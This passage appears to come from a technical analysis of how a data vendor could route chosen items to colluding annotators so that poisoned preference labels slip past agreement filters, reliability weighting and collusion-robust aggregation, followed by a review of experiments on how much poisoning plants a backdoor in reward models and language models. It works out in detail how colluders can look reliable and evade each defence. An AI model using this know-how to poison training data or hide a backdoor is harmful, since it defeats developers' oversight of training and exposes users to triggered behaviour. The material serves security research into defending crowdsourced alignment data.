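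The difference between these estimates matters for a vote. Suppose that 40 of the 100 annotators submit the same model's answer for every item, and that the model is right 90% of the time, like every other annotator. Then 35% of items will go to at least two of the 40, who form a majority, and the vote's error rate will rise from 2.8% to 5.3%. If only 11 annotators do this, they will have a majority on 3% of items, and the error rate will be 3.0%.

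This calculation treats a model's repeated answers as a single vote, which seems roughly right. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) found that a language model gave highly consistent labels when prompted repeatedly, even with a setting meant to encourage variety.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs. On average each was right 92% of the time. Three independent voters of that accuracy would reach about 98% by majority, but these three reached 93.3%. The researchers convert the average correlation between errors, ρ, into an effective number of voters:

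effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 3 and ρ = 0.56, the three models provide as much information as 1.4 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues caution that this number measures lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence when errors aren't independent. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

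Human annotators do better, but they are not independent either. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item, drawn from the same kind of data, are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, presumably in part because people find the same items hard. The 2.8% error rate for honest annotators in the worked example is therefore probably too low. The 0.59% chance of a colluding majority is unaffected, since it depends only on the number of colluders and on the draw being fair.

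## Why agreement filters and reliability weights favour the colluders

A client that lets the vendor assign items could try to clean up the labels afterwards by dropping annotators who often disagree with the others, dropping items without clear agreement, or giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable. Each method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, which is reasonable when people judge independently, because accurate annotators then agree more often than careless ones. But colluders who label the same item always agree, so they look like the best annotators on the items that matter to the attacker.

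*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey of aggregation methods, describes collusion as particularly harmful to algorithms that assume independent annotators. According to the survey, algorithms built to resist collusion treat the colluders as outliers. But when a vendor sends the triggered items only to colluders, the colluders are not outliers on those items, because nobody else labels those items.

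### Dropping annotators who disagree

In the worked example, an honest annotator matches the majority on 91% of items, and so does a colluder on their 270 ordinary items. On the 30 triggered items, all three annotators give the agreed false label, so the colluder matches every time. The colluder's overall agreement rate is therefore (270 × 0.91 + 30) / 300 = 91.9%. If a share s of a colluder's work consists of triggered items, the rate is 0.91 + 0.09s, so it rises with the share of items they deliberately mislabel.

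The 0.9-point advantage is too small to notice, because with 300 labels each, honest annotators' rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The colluders would appear throughout the ranking, slightly more often near the top.

The same check works well against an annotator who lies on items shared with honest people, because the honest votes contradict the lies. Suppose an annotator gives 30 false labels, and two honest annotators also label each of those items. The liar matches the majority on only 19% of them, and the liar's overall agreement rate falls to 83.8%, more than four standard deviations below the honest average.

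Researchers still use this kind of measure. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinion on Reddit, recruited annotators on Mechanical Turk and found that several prolific ones were labelling posts without reading them. The researchers calculated how often each worker's labels matched the majority label from the seven others who labelled the same post. They removed the labels of workers who scored below 0.25, and opened later batches only to workers who had completed at least 20 annotations with a score of 0.5 or more.

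These thresholds are suited to catching people who click at random, which was their purpose. A colluder who labels ordinary items carefully would pass easily and then gain access to more work through the allowlist.

Screening by agreement can also remove an honest annotator. Suppose the vendor assigns two colluders and the same honest annotator to each of the 50 triggered items. On those items, the honest annotator matches the majority only by making a mistake, so their overall agreement rate drops to 77.5%, probably the lowest in the job. A vendor that removes annotators for low agreement could dismiss the one person who had labelled the triggered items correctly, and the dismissal would look like routine quality control. To avoid giving one annotator such a low rate, the vendor could instead assign a different honest annotator to each of the 50 items, and each would lose at most one match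 out of 300.

### Dropping items without agreement

A unanimity filter keeps every triggered item, because all three colluders give the same answer, but only about 73% of ordinary items. That leaves all 50 triggered items and about 7,264 of the 9,950 ordinary ones, so the poisoned share of the dataset rises from 0.50% to 0.68%.

The change is larger if we look only at the wrong labels. Under majority voting, honest mistakes produce about 279 wrong consensus labels on ordinary items, so the 50 poisoned labels make up 15% of the errors. Requiring unanimity reduces the honest errors to about ten, and the poisoned labels then make up 83%.

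| | Majority vote | Unanimity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items kept | 9,950 | about 7,264 |
| Triggered items kept | 50 | 50 |
| Poisoned share of the dataset | 0.50% | 0.68% |
| Wrong labels from honest mistakes | about 279 | about 10 |
| Poisoned share of all wrong labels | 15% | 83% |

A stricter filter raises the poisoned share further. If the client buys five labels per item and requires all five to match, it keeps only 59% of ordinary items. The poisoned share then rises to 0.84%, provided the vendor fills all five places with colluders. Harder items also raise the share. With three annotators of accuracy 0.8, the client keeps 52% of ordinary items and the poisoned share is 0.96%. The number of poisoned items is still 50 in each case, so the higher share helps the attacker only if the trained model's behaviour depends on the share as well as the number.

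Unanimity has one advantage over a majority vote, in that a single honest annotator can block a false label. If every triggered item had two colluders and one honest annotator, the false label would survive only where the honest annotator made a mistake, on about five of the 50 items. The vendor therefore has to assign only colluders to the triggered items, which takes little extra effort if it controls assignment.

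NVIDIA's filter for HelpSteer3-Preference keeps the three closest scores out of as many as five, which gives honest annotators less power to block a label. Suppose three colluders score an item −2 and two honest annotators score it +2. The three closest scores are the colluders', so the filter discards the two honest scores as outliers. The remaining scores are identical, and the item passes with a final score of −2. Wang and colleagues also excluded items whose average rounded to zero from reward model training. Colluders who all give the same strong score avoid this exclusion too, while an item on which honest annotators disagree may be excluded.

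For the same reason, a high agreement statistic is weak evidence that the labels are honest. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 across HelpSteer3-Preference, where 1 is perfect agreement. They attribute it partly to strict recruitment and quality control, and partly to removing outlying scores and items with large disagreements. For the earlier HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues dropped about 10% of samples in a final step because the remaining helpfulness scores were too far apart. Steps like these remove a good deal of honest noise, but before anyone calculated the statistic, they would also remove the dissent that might have drawn attention to a routed item.

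### Giving more weight to reliable annotators

Reliability weighting might seem more promising, since one very accurate annotator can outvote two weaker ones. Suppose two colluders and one honest annotator label a triggered item, and the client's method has rated each colluder's accuracy at 0.9. Each colluder's vote has a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, so together they have 2 ln 9 = ln 81. The honest annotator, with an estimated accuracy of q, prevails only if

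ln(q / (1 − q)) > ln 81, which means q > 81/82 ≈ 98.8%.

Over 300 items, that allows at most three mistakes, while an honest annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 would make about 30. The weighted vote therefore gives the same result as a simple majority for almost any annotator the vendor is likely to employ.

More labels lower the threshold, but not by enough to help. If r = 5 and three annotators collude, the two honest annotators both need an estimated accuracy above 27/28, or 96.4%.

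The colluders' rating of 0.9 is too high, because they are right on 90% of their ordinary items but wrong on all their triggered ones, which makes their true accuracy 81%. Dawid-Skene estimation has no answer key, so when three colluders agree on a triggered item, it counts each of them as correct. It would rate them at about 0.91, slightly above honest annotators. It would also give the false label a probability of about 99.9%, since three matching votes from people rated 0.9 give odds of 9³, or 729 to 1.

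A vendor could push these ratings higher by sending colluders easy items for the rest of their work. A method that gives each annotator a single accuracy rating does not distinguish a skilled annotator from one who was given easy items. If two colluders each reached a rating of 0.95, an honest annotator would need a rating above 361/362, or about 99.7%, to outweigh them.

Current work on training language models makes agreement count for more. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object to training methods that treat a three-to-two vote the same as a five-to-zero vote. Their method estimates each annotator's reliability with a version of Dawid-Skene, then uses the estimates in direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each item gets a consistency score:

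s = 1 − H

Here H is the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote, which measures how evenly the vote is split. A unanimous item has s = 1. If three equally reliable annotators split two to one, s is 0.08. The method then multiplies the item's training loss by ½(1 + tanh(s/λ)), where λ controls how strongly the weights differ between items. With λ = 1, the unanimous item has a weight of 0.88 and the two-to-one item has a weight of 0.54.

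In the worked example, all 50 triggered items would have the highest weight, and their share of the total training weight would rise from 0.50% to 0.56%. This increase is smaller than under a unanimity filter because split items keep some weight.

Huang and colleagues report better results than standard methods on alignment benchmarks, and their approach makes sense for ordinary inconsistency. They acknowledge that some annotators may supply adversarial labels, but their method identifies unreliable annotators by their disagreement with others, which colluders avoid when the vendor routes items to them. They argue that estimating reliability and true preferences together avoids unfairly penalising people who label ambiguous items. However, their model has no separate term for an item's difficulty, so a vendor could probably still raise colluders' reliability ratings by giving them easy items.

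### When attackers receive random items

A reliability estimate can expose a liar only when honest annotators label the same items and contradict the lie. Miao, Chen and Fang, each with colleagues, have tested attacks on reliability weighting. Their attackers all add votes to items that already have honest labels, which they then have to overturn. A vendor that routes items can keep honest labels off an item altogether, so these experiments show how far attackers can exploit reliability weights without a vendor's main advantage.

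In the attack by Miao and colleagues, the malicious workers receive randomly selected items and can choose only how to label them. They agree with the honest workers on items where they have little chance of changing the result. This raises their estimated accuracy, which gives their labels more weight on items where the honest vote is easier to overturn. Miao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the aggregation method and all the honest labels. That is a strong assumption for an outsider, but a vendor would already have the honest labels.

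The researchers added simulated attackers to three sets of real crowd labels. Each attacker labelled as many items as an average honest worker. In the Duchenne Smile dataset, workers judged whether the smile in a photograph showed real enjoyment. It has 2,134 items with about eight honest labels each. In the Product dataset, workers decided whether two descriptions were of the same product. It has 8,315 pairs with three labels each. The Sentiment dataset has 1,000 tweets about companies, with 20 labels each.

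When 27% of the workers were malicious, Dawid-Skene changed nearly half of its consensus labels on Duchenne Smile, but no more than about 2% on Sentiment. A likely reason is that each tweet in Sentiment had 20 honest labels, and a few extra votes rarely overturn a large majority. But the number of labels per item can't be the whole explanation, because Product had only three and fewer of its labels changed than on Duchenne Smile. Honest workers may disagree more often about whether a smile is genuine, which would leave closer votes to overturn.

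On the smile data, just two attackers who provided 250 labels each changed more than 10% of the consensus labels, or over 213 items. Cruder attackers, including those who answered at random, achieved little. Dawid-Skene rated the random ones at about 0.5. When 5% of workers were malicious, the disguised attackers had high ratings relative to the honest workers on all three datasets.

These attackers wanted to spoil as many labels as possible. A backdoor needs particular labels on particular items, and workers who receive items at random would see few of those. But a vendor's colluders can gain reliability weight in the same way these attackers did. Routing makes this easier, because the colluders can label all their ordinary items honestly and still match the consensus when they lie.

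### When attackers choose their own items

Chen and colleagues let the attackers choose which items to label as well as how to label them. The best targets are items on which honest workers already disagree, because a few more votes can reverse the result without making the attackers look unreliable. The attackers also don't need to know which aggregation method the client uses, because they plan their labels against a substitute method and submit the same labels to the client.

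The experiments used four datasets, two of which appear to be the Product and Sentiment data from the earlier study, and eight aggregation rules, including majority voting, Dawid-Skene and ZenCrowd. ZenCrowd is close to the simplified Dawid-Skene with one accuracy per person. In one experiment, five attackers could each label half of the items. The table shows how many correct consensus labels became wrong, averaged over all eight rules, when the attackers planned against either Dawid-Skene or ZenCrowd.

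| Dataset | Honest labels per item | Correct labels overturned | Attackers' measured reliability | Normal workers' measured reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temp: order of events | 10 | 26% | 0.754 | 0.840 |
| rte: whether one sentence follows from another | 10 | 41% | 0.741 | 0.835 |
| sentiment: opinions of companies | 20 | 11% | 0.869 | 0.795 |
| ER: matching products | 3 | 55% | 0.905 | 0.786 |

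The attack did the most damage on the dataset with the fewest honest labels per item and the least on the dataset with the most. This is what we would expect if honest labels are the main obstacle, but four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in other ways. On the product data, five attackers could outnumber the three honest workers on an item, which makes this test close to what a vendor could do by routing items to colluders.

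However, this required each attacker to label half of the product data, about 4,158 items, while the average normal worker labelled 142. An attacker who labelled that many would stand out in any record of who labelled what, whereas routed colluders label no more items than anyone else.

The reliability figures in the table come from a different experiment, in which two attackers each labelled as many items as an average normal worker. The researchers measured reliability with ten randomly selected items whose answers they knew. Chen and colleagues say that their attackers showed even higher abilities than normal workers on average, but the averages over all four datasets were nearly equal, at 0.817 for the attackers and 0.814 for the normal workers. The attackers scored higher on two datasets, sentiment and ER, and clearly lower on the other two. They consistently looked more reliable than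 attackers who used simpler strategies, including the earlier one by Miao and colleagues.

The attack was much weaker in another test, where the attackers could see the honest labels on only 30% of the items. Three of the datasets had five attackers and the product data had one, and each attacker labelled up to 30% of the items. They overturned between 0.16% and 1.84% of correct labels, several times more than the earlier attack but far below the rates in the table. Some of the drop comes from labelling fewer items, so lack of information may not explain all of it.

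Attackers who must overturn honest votes need to know where those votes are close. A routing vendor would not need this information, because it could have colluders supply every vote on an item, leaving no honest votes to predict.

### Attacks on particular items

Of these attacks, the one that Fang, Sun and colleagues developed in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) is closest in aim to a backdoor. The attacker picks target items and tries to move their consensus values as far as possible. The labels are numbers, such as a rating from −100 to 100 for how strongly a text expresses an emotion, rather than choices.

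They attacked two aggregation methods that estimate reliability and consensus values together. One of them, called CRH, measures how far each worker's ratings are from the consensus, using the squared distance, and gives the worker a weight of

w = ln(total distance for all workers / distance for this worker)

A worker who stays closer to the consensus therefore has more influence. Suppose 100 annotators make similar errors, but five of them collude on a tenth of their items and have zero distance from the consensus there because they give identical labels. Their weights would be about 4.71, compared with 4.60 for the others, so the colluders get a slightly higher weight, as they do under Dawid-Skene.

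The researchers tested their attack on simulated data, 700 texts rated for emotion, and temperature forecasts for 88 American cities. They chose target items at random from those rated by at least ten workers, and set the number of attackers so that honest workers were in the majority on every target. This is the clearest difference from targeted routing, where the attacker first removes that majority.

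Even so, the attack worked. On the emotion data, each text had ten honest ratings, so when 10% of workers were malicious, each target received one malicious rating. The average estimation error under CRH was 93.69, a squared distance that corresponds to a typical shift of about 9.7 points on a scale 200 points wide. That is a substantial effect for one rating in eleven, but it would not usually turn a strongly positive rating into a negative one.

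The attackers rated some target items much as honest workers did, because they had little chance of changing the result on those items. This raised their weight on the other targets. When 20% of workers were malicious, attackers using this strategy had higher weights under CRH than the honest workers.

### Two defences and what they assume

Fang and colleagues also tested two defences. The first, Median-of-Weighted-Average, does not require the client to know that an attack is under way. For each item, the client sorts the workers by the value they gave, divides them into four or five groups, and takes a weighted average within each group. The median of those averages is the consensus. If the attackers are a minority, their extreme values tend to fall into groups at one end, where they have little effect on the median.

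The other defence, Maximize Influence of Estimation, tries to remove the attackers. The client calculates how much leaving out each worker's labels would change the consensus values, then drops the workers whose labels have the largest effect. The client must already know that an attack is under way and how many workers are malicious, but it does not need to know which items are targeted.

Both defences substantially reduced the errors. Removing influential workers worked better, but Fang and colleagues caution that the comparison is unfair because that defence starts with more information. Neither defence was reliable against large groups. When 30% of workers were malicious, the median defence still left an average error of 14.57 on the weather data. This is again a squared distance, so the typical shift was about 3.8 degrees.

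Under targeted routing, the median defence fails as soon as colluders have a majority on an item. Suppose ten people rate a text, and six are colluders who all give it −100. When the ratings are sorted by value and divided into five pairs, the colluders' ratings fill three pairs, so the median is −100. Four colluders would fill only two pairs, and the median would come from honest workers. The defence can limit the influence of a minority, but someone else must ensure that the attackers are a minority.

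Removing influential workers fails in a different way. If three colluders give a triggered item the same label, leaving one of them out does not change the average. In the worked example, this is true of a tenth of a colluder's items, so with equal weights their influence score is about 10% lower than an honest annotator's. A client that removed the five highest scorers would be slightly less likely to remove a colluder than one that removed five annotators at random.

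The result is worse if the vendor leaves one honest annotator on each triggered item. Removing the honest vote shifts the average twice as far as removing one colluder's vote, and because the measure squares the shift, the honest vote counts four times as much. If the same honest annotator labelled all 50 triggered items, their influence score would be nearly twice as high as anyone else's, and the client would remove them first.

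## What can be detected from the labels alone

Researchers have designed aggregation methods to withstand collusion, and these are stronger than agreement filters and reliability weights. If one of them worked against targeted routing, a client could correct the vote using only the table of who gave which label to which item. But there is a mathematical limit on what any such method can do, and targeted routing makes that limit much worse for the client.

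### Two explanations for the same labels

Jagabathula and colleagues proved this limit for k colluders who are outnumbered by honest annotators but can see the honest labels. They assumed that honest annotators never make mistakes, to isolate the effect of collusion. The theorem covers every aggregation rule that treats annotators and items as interchangeable, meaning that the client has no outside reason to trust one annotator over another.

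A small example shows how the argument works. Cleo labels only the first two items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | A | A |
| Ben | A | B | B | B |
| Cleo | A | B | | |

Suppose Ana and Cleo are honest, Ben is a colluder, and the right answer to items 3 and 4 is A. The table would look the same if Ben and Cleo were honest, Ana were the colluder, and the right answer were B. Cleo's labels can't distinguish the two cases, because Ana and Ben both agree with her wherever they can be compared. Any rule that uses only the labels must give the same output in both cases, so it gets each disputed item wrong in one of them, and at least one item wrong in the worse case.

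With more colluders, each can imitate a different honest annotator. In the worst case, every rule then gets at least L items wrong:

L = ½ × (the largest number of items whose honest labels all come from the same k people)

In the example, k = 1 and Ana supplied all the honest labels on two items, so L = 1.

The limit therefore depends on which annotators labelled which items. Suppose 100 honest annotators supply three labels for each of 10,000 items under random assignment, and five colluders add votes. The colluders want to imitate five honest annotators who supplied all three honest labels on many items. A group of five has only 0.6 such items on average, and even the group with the most, out of 75 million, would typically have eight or nine. L is then about 4.

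Under targeted routing, the 50 triggered items have no honest labels. All 50 count towards the total whichever honest people the colluders imitate, so L is at least 25 even under the best possible rule. A rule that accepts unanimous votes gets all 50 wrong.

If we knew that Ana was honest, we could use her labels to work out the correct answers in the small example. This wouldn't work for the triggered items, because no honest annotator labelled them.

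### An upper bound that requires an honest label

Jagabathula and colleagues also designed an algorithm that limits the damage. For every disputed item, it gives one penalty to an annotator on each side, choosing them so that penalties are spread as evenly as possible. The item then gets the label chosen by the side whose penalized annotator has fewer penalties overall. If a few colluders lie on many items, they must share many penalties, so their labels tend to lose.

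If each item has at least one correct honest label, the colluders can spoil at most

U = d₁ + d₂ + … + d₍₂ₖ₊ₘ₎

items, where m is the number of honest annotators who make mistakes. The d values are the penalties that honest annotators would receive if the algorithm were run on their labels alone and counted every item, from largest to smallest. When honest annotators are perfect and the d values all differ, U is within a constant factor of the unavoidable damage, so no other rule could do much better.

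Unanimous items produce no penalties because they give no information about who is honest. The triggered items are all unanimous, and they also violate the condition that each item has a correct label from an honest annotator.

Even if the client met that condition, the guarantee would be too loose to exclude a backdoor. With 95 perfect honest annotators and 10,000 items, each d is about 105, so five colluders could spoil up to about 1,050 items. If all 95 honest annotators sometimes make mistakes, as real annotators do, m is 95 and the bound is at least 10,000 items, which is the whole job.

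The algorithms are still useful against ordinary bad work. On five real datasets, removing up to ten of the annotators they ranked as most suspicious improved the accuracy of six aggregation rules by an average of 9.8%.

### Three methods that tolerate collusion

Other methods look at how often pairs of annotators agree. If two honest annotators have accuracies p and q and err independently, their agreement rate a satisfies

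2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

When two annotators choose between two labels and make errors independently, 2 × (agreement rate) − 1 equals the product of their individual values of 2 × (accuracy) − 1. For example, two annotators with accuracy 0.9 agree on 82% of items, so both sides of the equation equal 0.64. With enough pairs, a client can work backwards from agreement rates to accuracies. Colluders break this pattern because their errors are not independent, and the methods differ in how they deal with this.

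Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, add a term for shared mistakes. If e and f are two annotators' error rates, then

a = 1 − e − f + 2ef + 2c

where c is positive if the two tend to make mistakes on the same items. An honest annotator has c = 0 with everyone, because they are equally likely to err on any item. The method looks for a large group of annotators who fit this description. It requires at least n/2 + 2 honest annotators out of n, each with an error rate below one half, so 52 out of 100 would be enough. The others can collude perfectly and lie on whichever items they like. If exactly half are honest, two different solutions can fit the same agreement rates.

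*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) estimates each annotator's skill, 2p − 1, where p is the probability that they label an item correctly. Its algorithm makes a separate estimate from the annotator's agreement with each other annotator who labelled some of the same items. It discards the F highest and F lowest estimates, averages the rest, and repeats with the updated skills. A few colluders can't pull the average far, because the algorithm discards their most extreme values.

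This works if and only if the network of annotators with items in common is "2F + 1-robust", meaning that for any two separate groups in the network, at least one has a member with 2F + 1 or more connections outside the group. Ma and Olshevsky estimate that random assignment can tolerate about 16% adversaries, but this comes from a formula for very large crowds and isn't a guarantee for a job with 100 annotators. When they added randomly selected adversaries to 17 public datasets, their method beat all the alternatives on 16 of them.

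Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, divide annotators into two groups by their patterns of agreement. To tell which group is honest, the client must either assume that most annotators are honest or identify one it trusts. With K possible labels, the method needs more than K² honest annotators, so more than four when there are two labels. It also assumes that colluders choose their labels without seeing the honest ones.

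In simulations with 60 annotators and 5,000 items, Traganitis and Giannakis found that detection depended heavily on how attackers labelled the items they weren't corrupting. When 30% of annotators were attackers and gave the true answer on all of those items, the method detected them almost perfectly. When the attackers instead made ordinary mistakes on those items and corrupted only a small share of the data, the method put all the annotators in one group and detected no attackers. The colluders in the worked example behave in this second way.

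### How colluders escape these methods

In the worked example, 95 of the 100 annotators are honest, which easily meets the requirements for how many must be. But those requirements apply to the whole crowd, while the vendor removes the honest majority only on the triggered items, and the attack then escapes detection.

1. On ordinary items, each colluder answers normally and agrees with an honest partner 82% of the time, the same rate as between two honest annotators.
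2. Colluders and honest annotators never label the same triggered item, so no honest label contradicts a false one.
3. A method that estimates a colluder's accuracy from agreement with honest annotators gives 0.9.
4. The weighted vote on a triggered item then returns the false label, as it does under Dawid-Skene.

The one remaining trace is that colluders agree with each other too often. Each pair of colluders shares about 15 triggered items and five ordinary ones, and agrees on about 19 of the 20. Kleindessner and Awasthi's method therefore gives c ≈ 0.07 instead of zero.

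However, with so little data, honest pairs produce similar values by chance. An average pair shares only six items, so its measured agreement rate has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, or an error of 0.08 in c. Nearly a third of honest pairs that share six items agree on all of them. The number of items that colluders share is more unusual than their rate of agreement, but that number is evidence about how items were assigned.

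The method of Ma and Olshevsky would tend to discard this trace. Without sampling noise, agreement between two colluders would imply a skill of about 1.14, above the maximum of 1. The algorithm would remove this as an extreme value and keep the estimates from honest partners, which are all 0.8. It would correctly estimate how the colluder behaves with honest annotators but still accept the false labels.

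More overlap would not necessarily make the colluders easier to identify. If all 100 annotators labelled all 10,000 items, two colluders would agree on 82.1% of them, compared with 82.0% for two honest annotators. The difference is small because only 0.5% of the items are triggered. The client would still be safe, because the 95 honest annotators would outvote the five colluders on every item.

A client could also try to guess the trigger by searching for words or topics on which annotators disagree too little. Honest annotators of accuracy 0.9 are unanimous on 73% of items, so the chance that they would be unanimous on 50 particular items is about one in seven million. But annotators also rarely disagree on easy topics, and colluders who need only a majority can include an occasional dissenting vote.

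### Aggregation rules under targeted attack

*Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared eight aggregation rules on the Product data, which has three labels per item, and on 1,000 tweets with 20 labels each. It added simulated attackers and assigned items at random.

When attackers lied on every item, Dawid-Skene was among the best rules. Each rule's score is the area under its accuracy curve as the share of attackers rises from 0 to 50%. On the Product data, Dawid-Skene scored 42.9, compared with 34.8 for simple majority voting and 32.2 for MV-Soft, which penalises annotators more when fewer others agree with them.

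The ranking changed when attackers lied only about selected items (20% of the Product data and 10% of the tweets). Overall accuracy generally rose as more attackers joined, because they answered the other items truthfully. But accuracy on the targeted items fell, most sharply under Dawid-Skene and BCC, a related Bayesian method. MV-Soft and the neural network LAA-S held up best. A client that judged rules by overall accuracy could therefore choose one of the rules most vulnerable to a backdoor.

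MV-Soft's formula gives a smaller penalty to annotators who form the majority on a disputed item, which casts doubt on Tahmasebian and colleagues' suggestion that it does well because it penalises attackers in the majority. Jagabathula and colleagues analyse the same formula and give an example in which colluders outnumber honest annotators on every item and receive smaller penalties. Neither paper's account applies to items on which everyone agrees.

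### Correcting for who labels which items

Another approach corrects for differences in how likely annotators are to label an item. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) divides each vote by the estimated probability that the annotator would label that item. A vote from someone with a 50% chance of labelling it has a weight of 2, while a vote from someone with a 5% chance has a weight of 20.

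On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, with two labels per item, the correction improved accuracy by up to 4.0 percentage points for majority voting, 4.1 for Dawid-Skene and 2.1 for GLAD, which also models item difficulty. People who labelled more items in that dataset tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.38). On two other datasets, where the correlation was close to zero, the correction made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy. A client usually can't tell in advance which case applies, because measuring the correlation requires the true labels.

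The correction also helped against simulated colluders, but those colluders answered every item, which gave their votes low weights. Routed colluders do not stand out in this way. Honest annotators have zero probability of appearing on a triggered item, so there are no honest votes to reweight.

The method looks more promising if the vendor leaves one honest annotator on each triggered item. Suppose two of the five colluders and one of the 95 honest annotators label each of these items. If the client knew the true probabilities, each colluder's vote would have a weight of 2.5 and the honest vote a weight of 95, so the honest vote would win by 95 to 5. But the client has to estimate these probabilities from a single sparse record, and Ueda and colleagues did not test this kind of attack. The same weights would also be harmful in a specialist queue, where one stray outsider could outvote two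 doctors.

### Recent work on preference data

Some recent theory, such as *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), still assumes that annotators' labels are independent once the true label is fixed. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) allows for adversaries who systematically give the opposite of the true label. These adversaries are much easier to handle than colluders who label nine-tenths of their items honestly.

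Research on preference data has also sought better ways to assess annotators. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) examines how closely annotators follow the standard model of preference labels and how to motivate them to do so, but does not address poisoned labels. *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows users answers from two language models, one known to be better, and uses their choices to filter and weight their labels. This could identify careless users, but a colluder who judges ordinary items well would get a good rating.

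Checking the trained reward model's accuracy may not help either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that corrupting between one-sixth and one-third of preference labels halved the reward signal but left standard pairwise accuracy virtually unchanged. Wu did not study colluding annotators, but if accuracy barely changes with that much corruption, it is unlikely to reveal 50 false labels among 10,000.

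### How much honest overlap would be enough

All these methods have more evidence to use if some honest labels reach the triggered items. The table compares what each method needs with what targeted routing leaves available in the worked example.

| Method | Overlap needed | Overlap under targeted routing |
|---|---|---|
| Jagabathula and colleagues | At least one correct honest label on every item | None on the 50 triggered items |
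| Kleindessner and Awasthi | About 650 shared items per pair, to measure all agreement rates within 10 points | About six per pair |
| Ma and Olshevsky | An 11-robust network, to allow for five colluders | Network is dense enough, but honest and colluding annotators share no triggered items |
| Traganitis and Giannakis | No fixed minimum; about 200 shared items per pair in their simulation | About six per pair |
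| Ueda and colleagues | Some chance that an honest annotator labels each item | No chance on triggered items |

The figure of 650 shared items comes from a formula in Kleindessner and Awasthi's paper, applied to 100 annotators with 95% confidence. The bound is cautious, so fewer items might be enough in practice. But the shared items have to include triggered ones, or the client will only measure the colluders' honest work more precisely.

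If one label on each triggered item were honest, about 45 of the 50 items would have a split vote, compared with 13 or 14 in an ordinary group of 50. A client that compared items by content might notice the difference. The colluders would be harder to identify, because their agreement with honest annotators would fall only from 82% to about 79%, a drop of 1.4 standard deviations.

The two colluders would still win the vote, so a simple majority can protect a triggered item only if at least two of its three labels come from honest annotators.

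## How many routed items a model needs to learn a trigger

Premise 5 is that 50 false consensus labels in a dataset of 10,000 (0.5%) are enough to change the model's behaviour when the trigger appears. In experiments on fairly small open models, 0.5% was enough to corrupt a reward model, but corrupting the language model trained with it usually took a higher percentage.

### Corrupting the reward model is the easy part

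In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr used about 42,500 conversations from a public dataset by the AI company Anthropic. For each conversation, a single annotator had written the prompt and picked the less harmful of two answers. In a random subset, the researchers added a trigger to each prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then trained reward models built on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, Meta's 2023 language model.

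Without poisoning, the smaller reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 26.7% of test pairs containing the trigger. Poisoning 212 of the 42,500 conversations, or 0.5%, raised the figure to 57.5%. (One line of the paper mistakenly gives this share as 0.05%.) Poisoning 5% raised the figure to 71.8%, and poisoning 10% added only one more point. Accuracy without the trigger stayed near 74% throughout, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have detected the poisoning. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) likewise found that poisoned reward models strongly favoured the attacker's answers, even over those originally marked as preferred.

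Rando and Tramèr then trained language models against the poisoned reward models using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The backdoor emerged in the language model only at a poisoning rate of 5%, but 3% was enough in two cases. If they ran PPO twice over the data, the backdoor emerged but was weaker. If they poisoned only one harmful topic, it worked mainly on that topic. They measured the backdoor by having a clean reward model score the answers to 224 test prompts, so there is no attack success rate to compare with later work.

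Even the 5% figure depends on conditions that favour the attacker. The researchers reused the same prompts for PPO, so the trigger appeared again and the language model was rewarded for harmful answers to prompts containing it. If a client uses new prompts at this stage, the trigger might never appear in them. The researchers also included the poisoned conversations in supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Rando and Tramèr say that the attack works without this step, but a more recent experiment gives some reason to doubt that.

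### Poisoning only the preference labels

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned each training stage separately. Poisoning 5% of the preference labels and then running PPO on Qwen3 1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba, did not produce a meaningful rate of harmful answers when the fine-tuning data were clean. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model, was more vulnerable. With 2% of the labels poisoned, the model gave harmful answers to all the triggered test questions, and with smaller shares it gave them to fewer.

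*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower figure for DPO, 0.5%, but only for items selected using full access to the model under attack. GPT-4 rated how harmful the answers were, from 1 to 5. On Llama 2 7B after five passes over the data, poisoning a random 0.5% of items gave a rating of 2.26, no higher than the 2.30 from a random 0.1%. Poisoning the selected 0.5% gave 3.42, which random poisoning matched only at about 4%. *SAFER* (2025) repeats the 0.5% figure without mentioning the selection, which makes the attack sound easier than it was.

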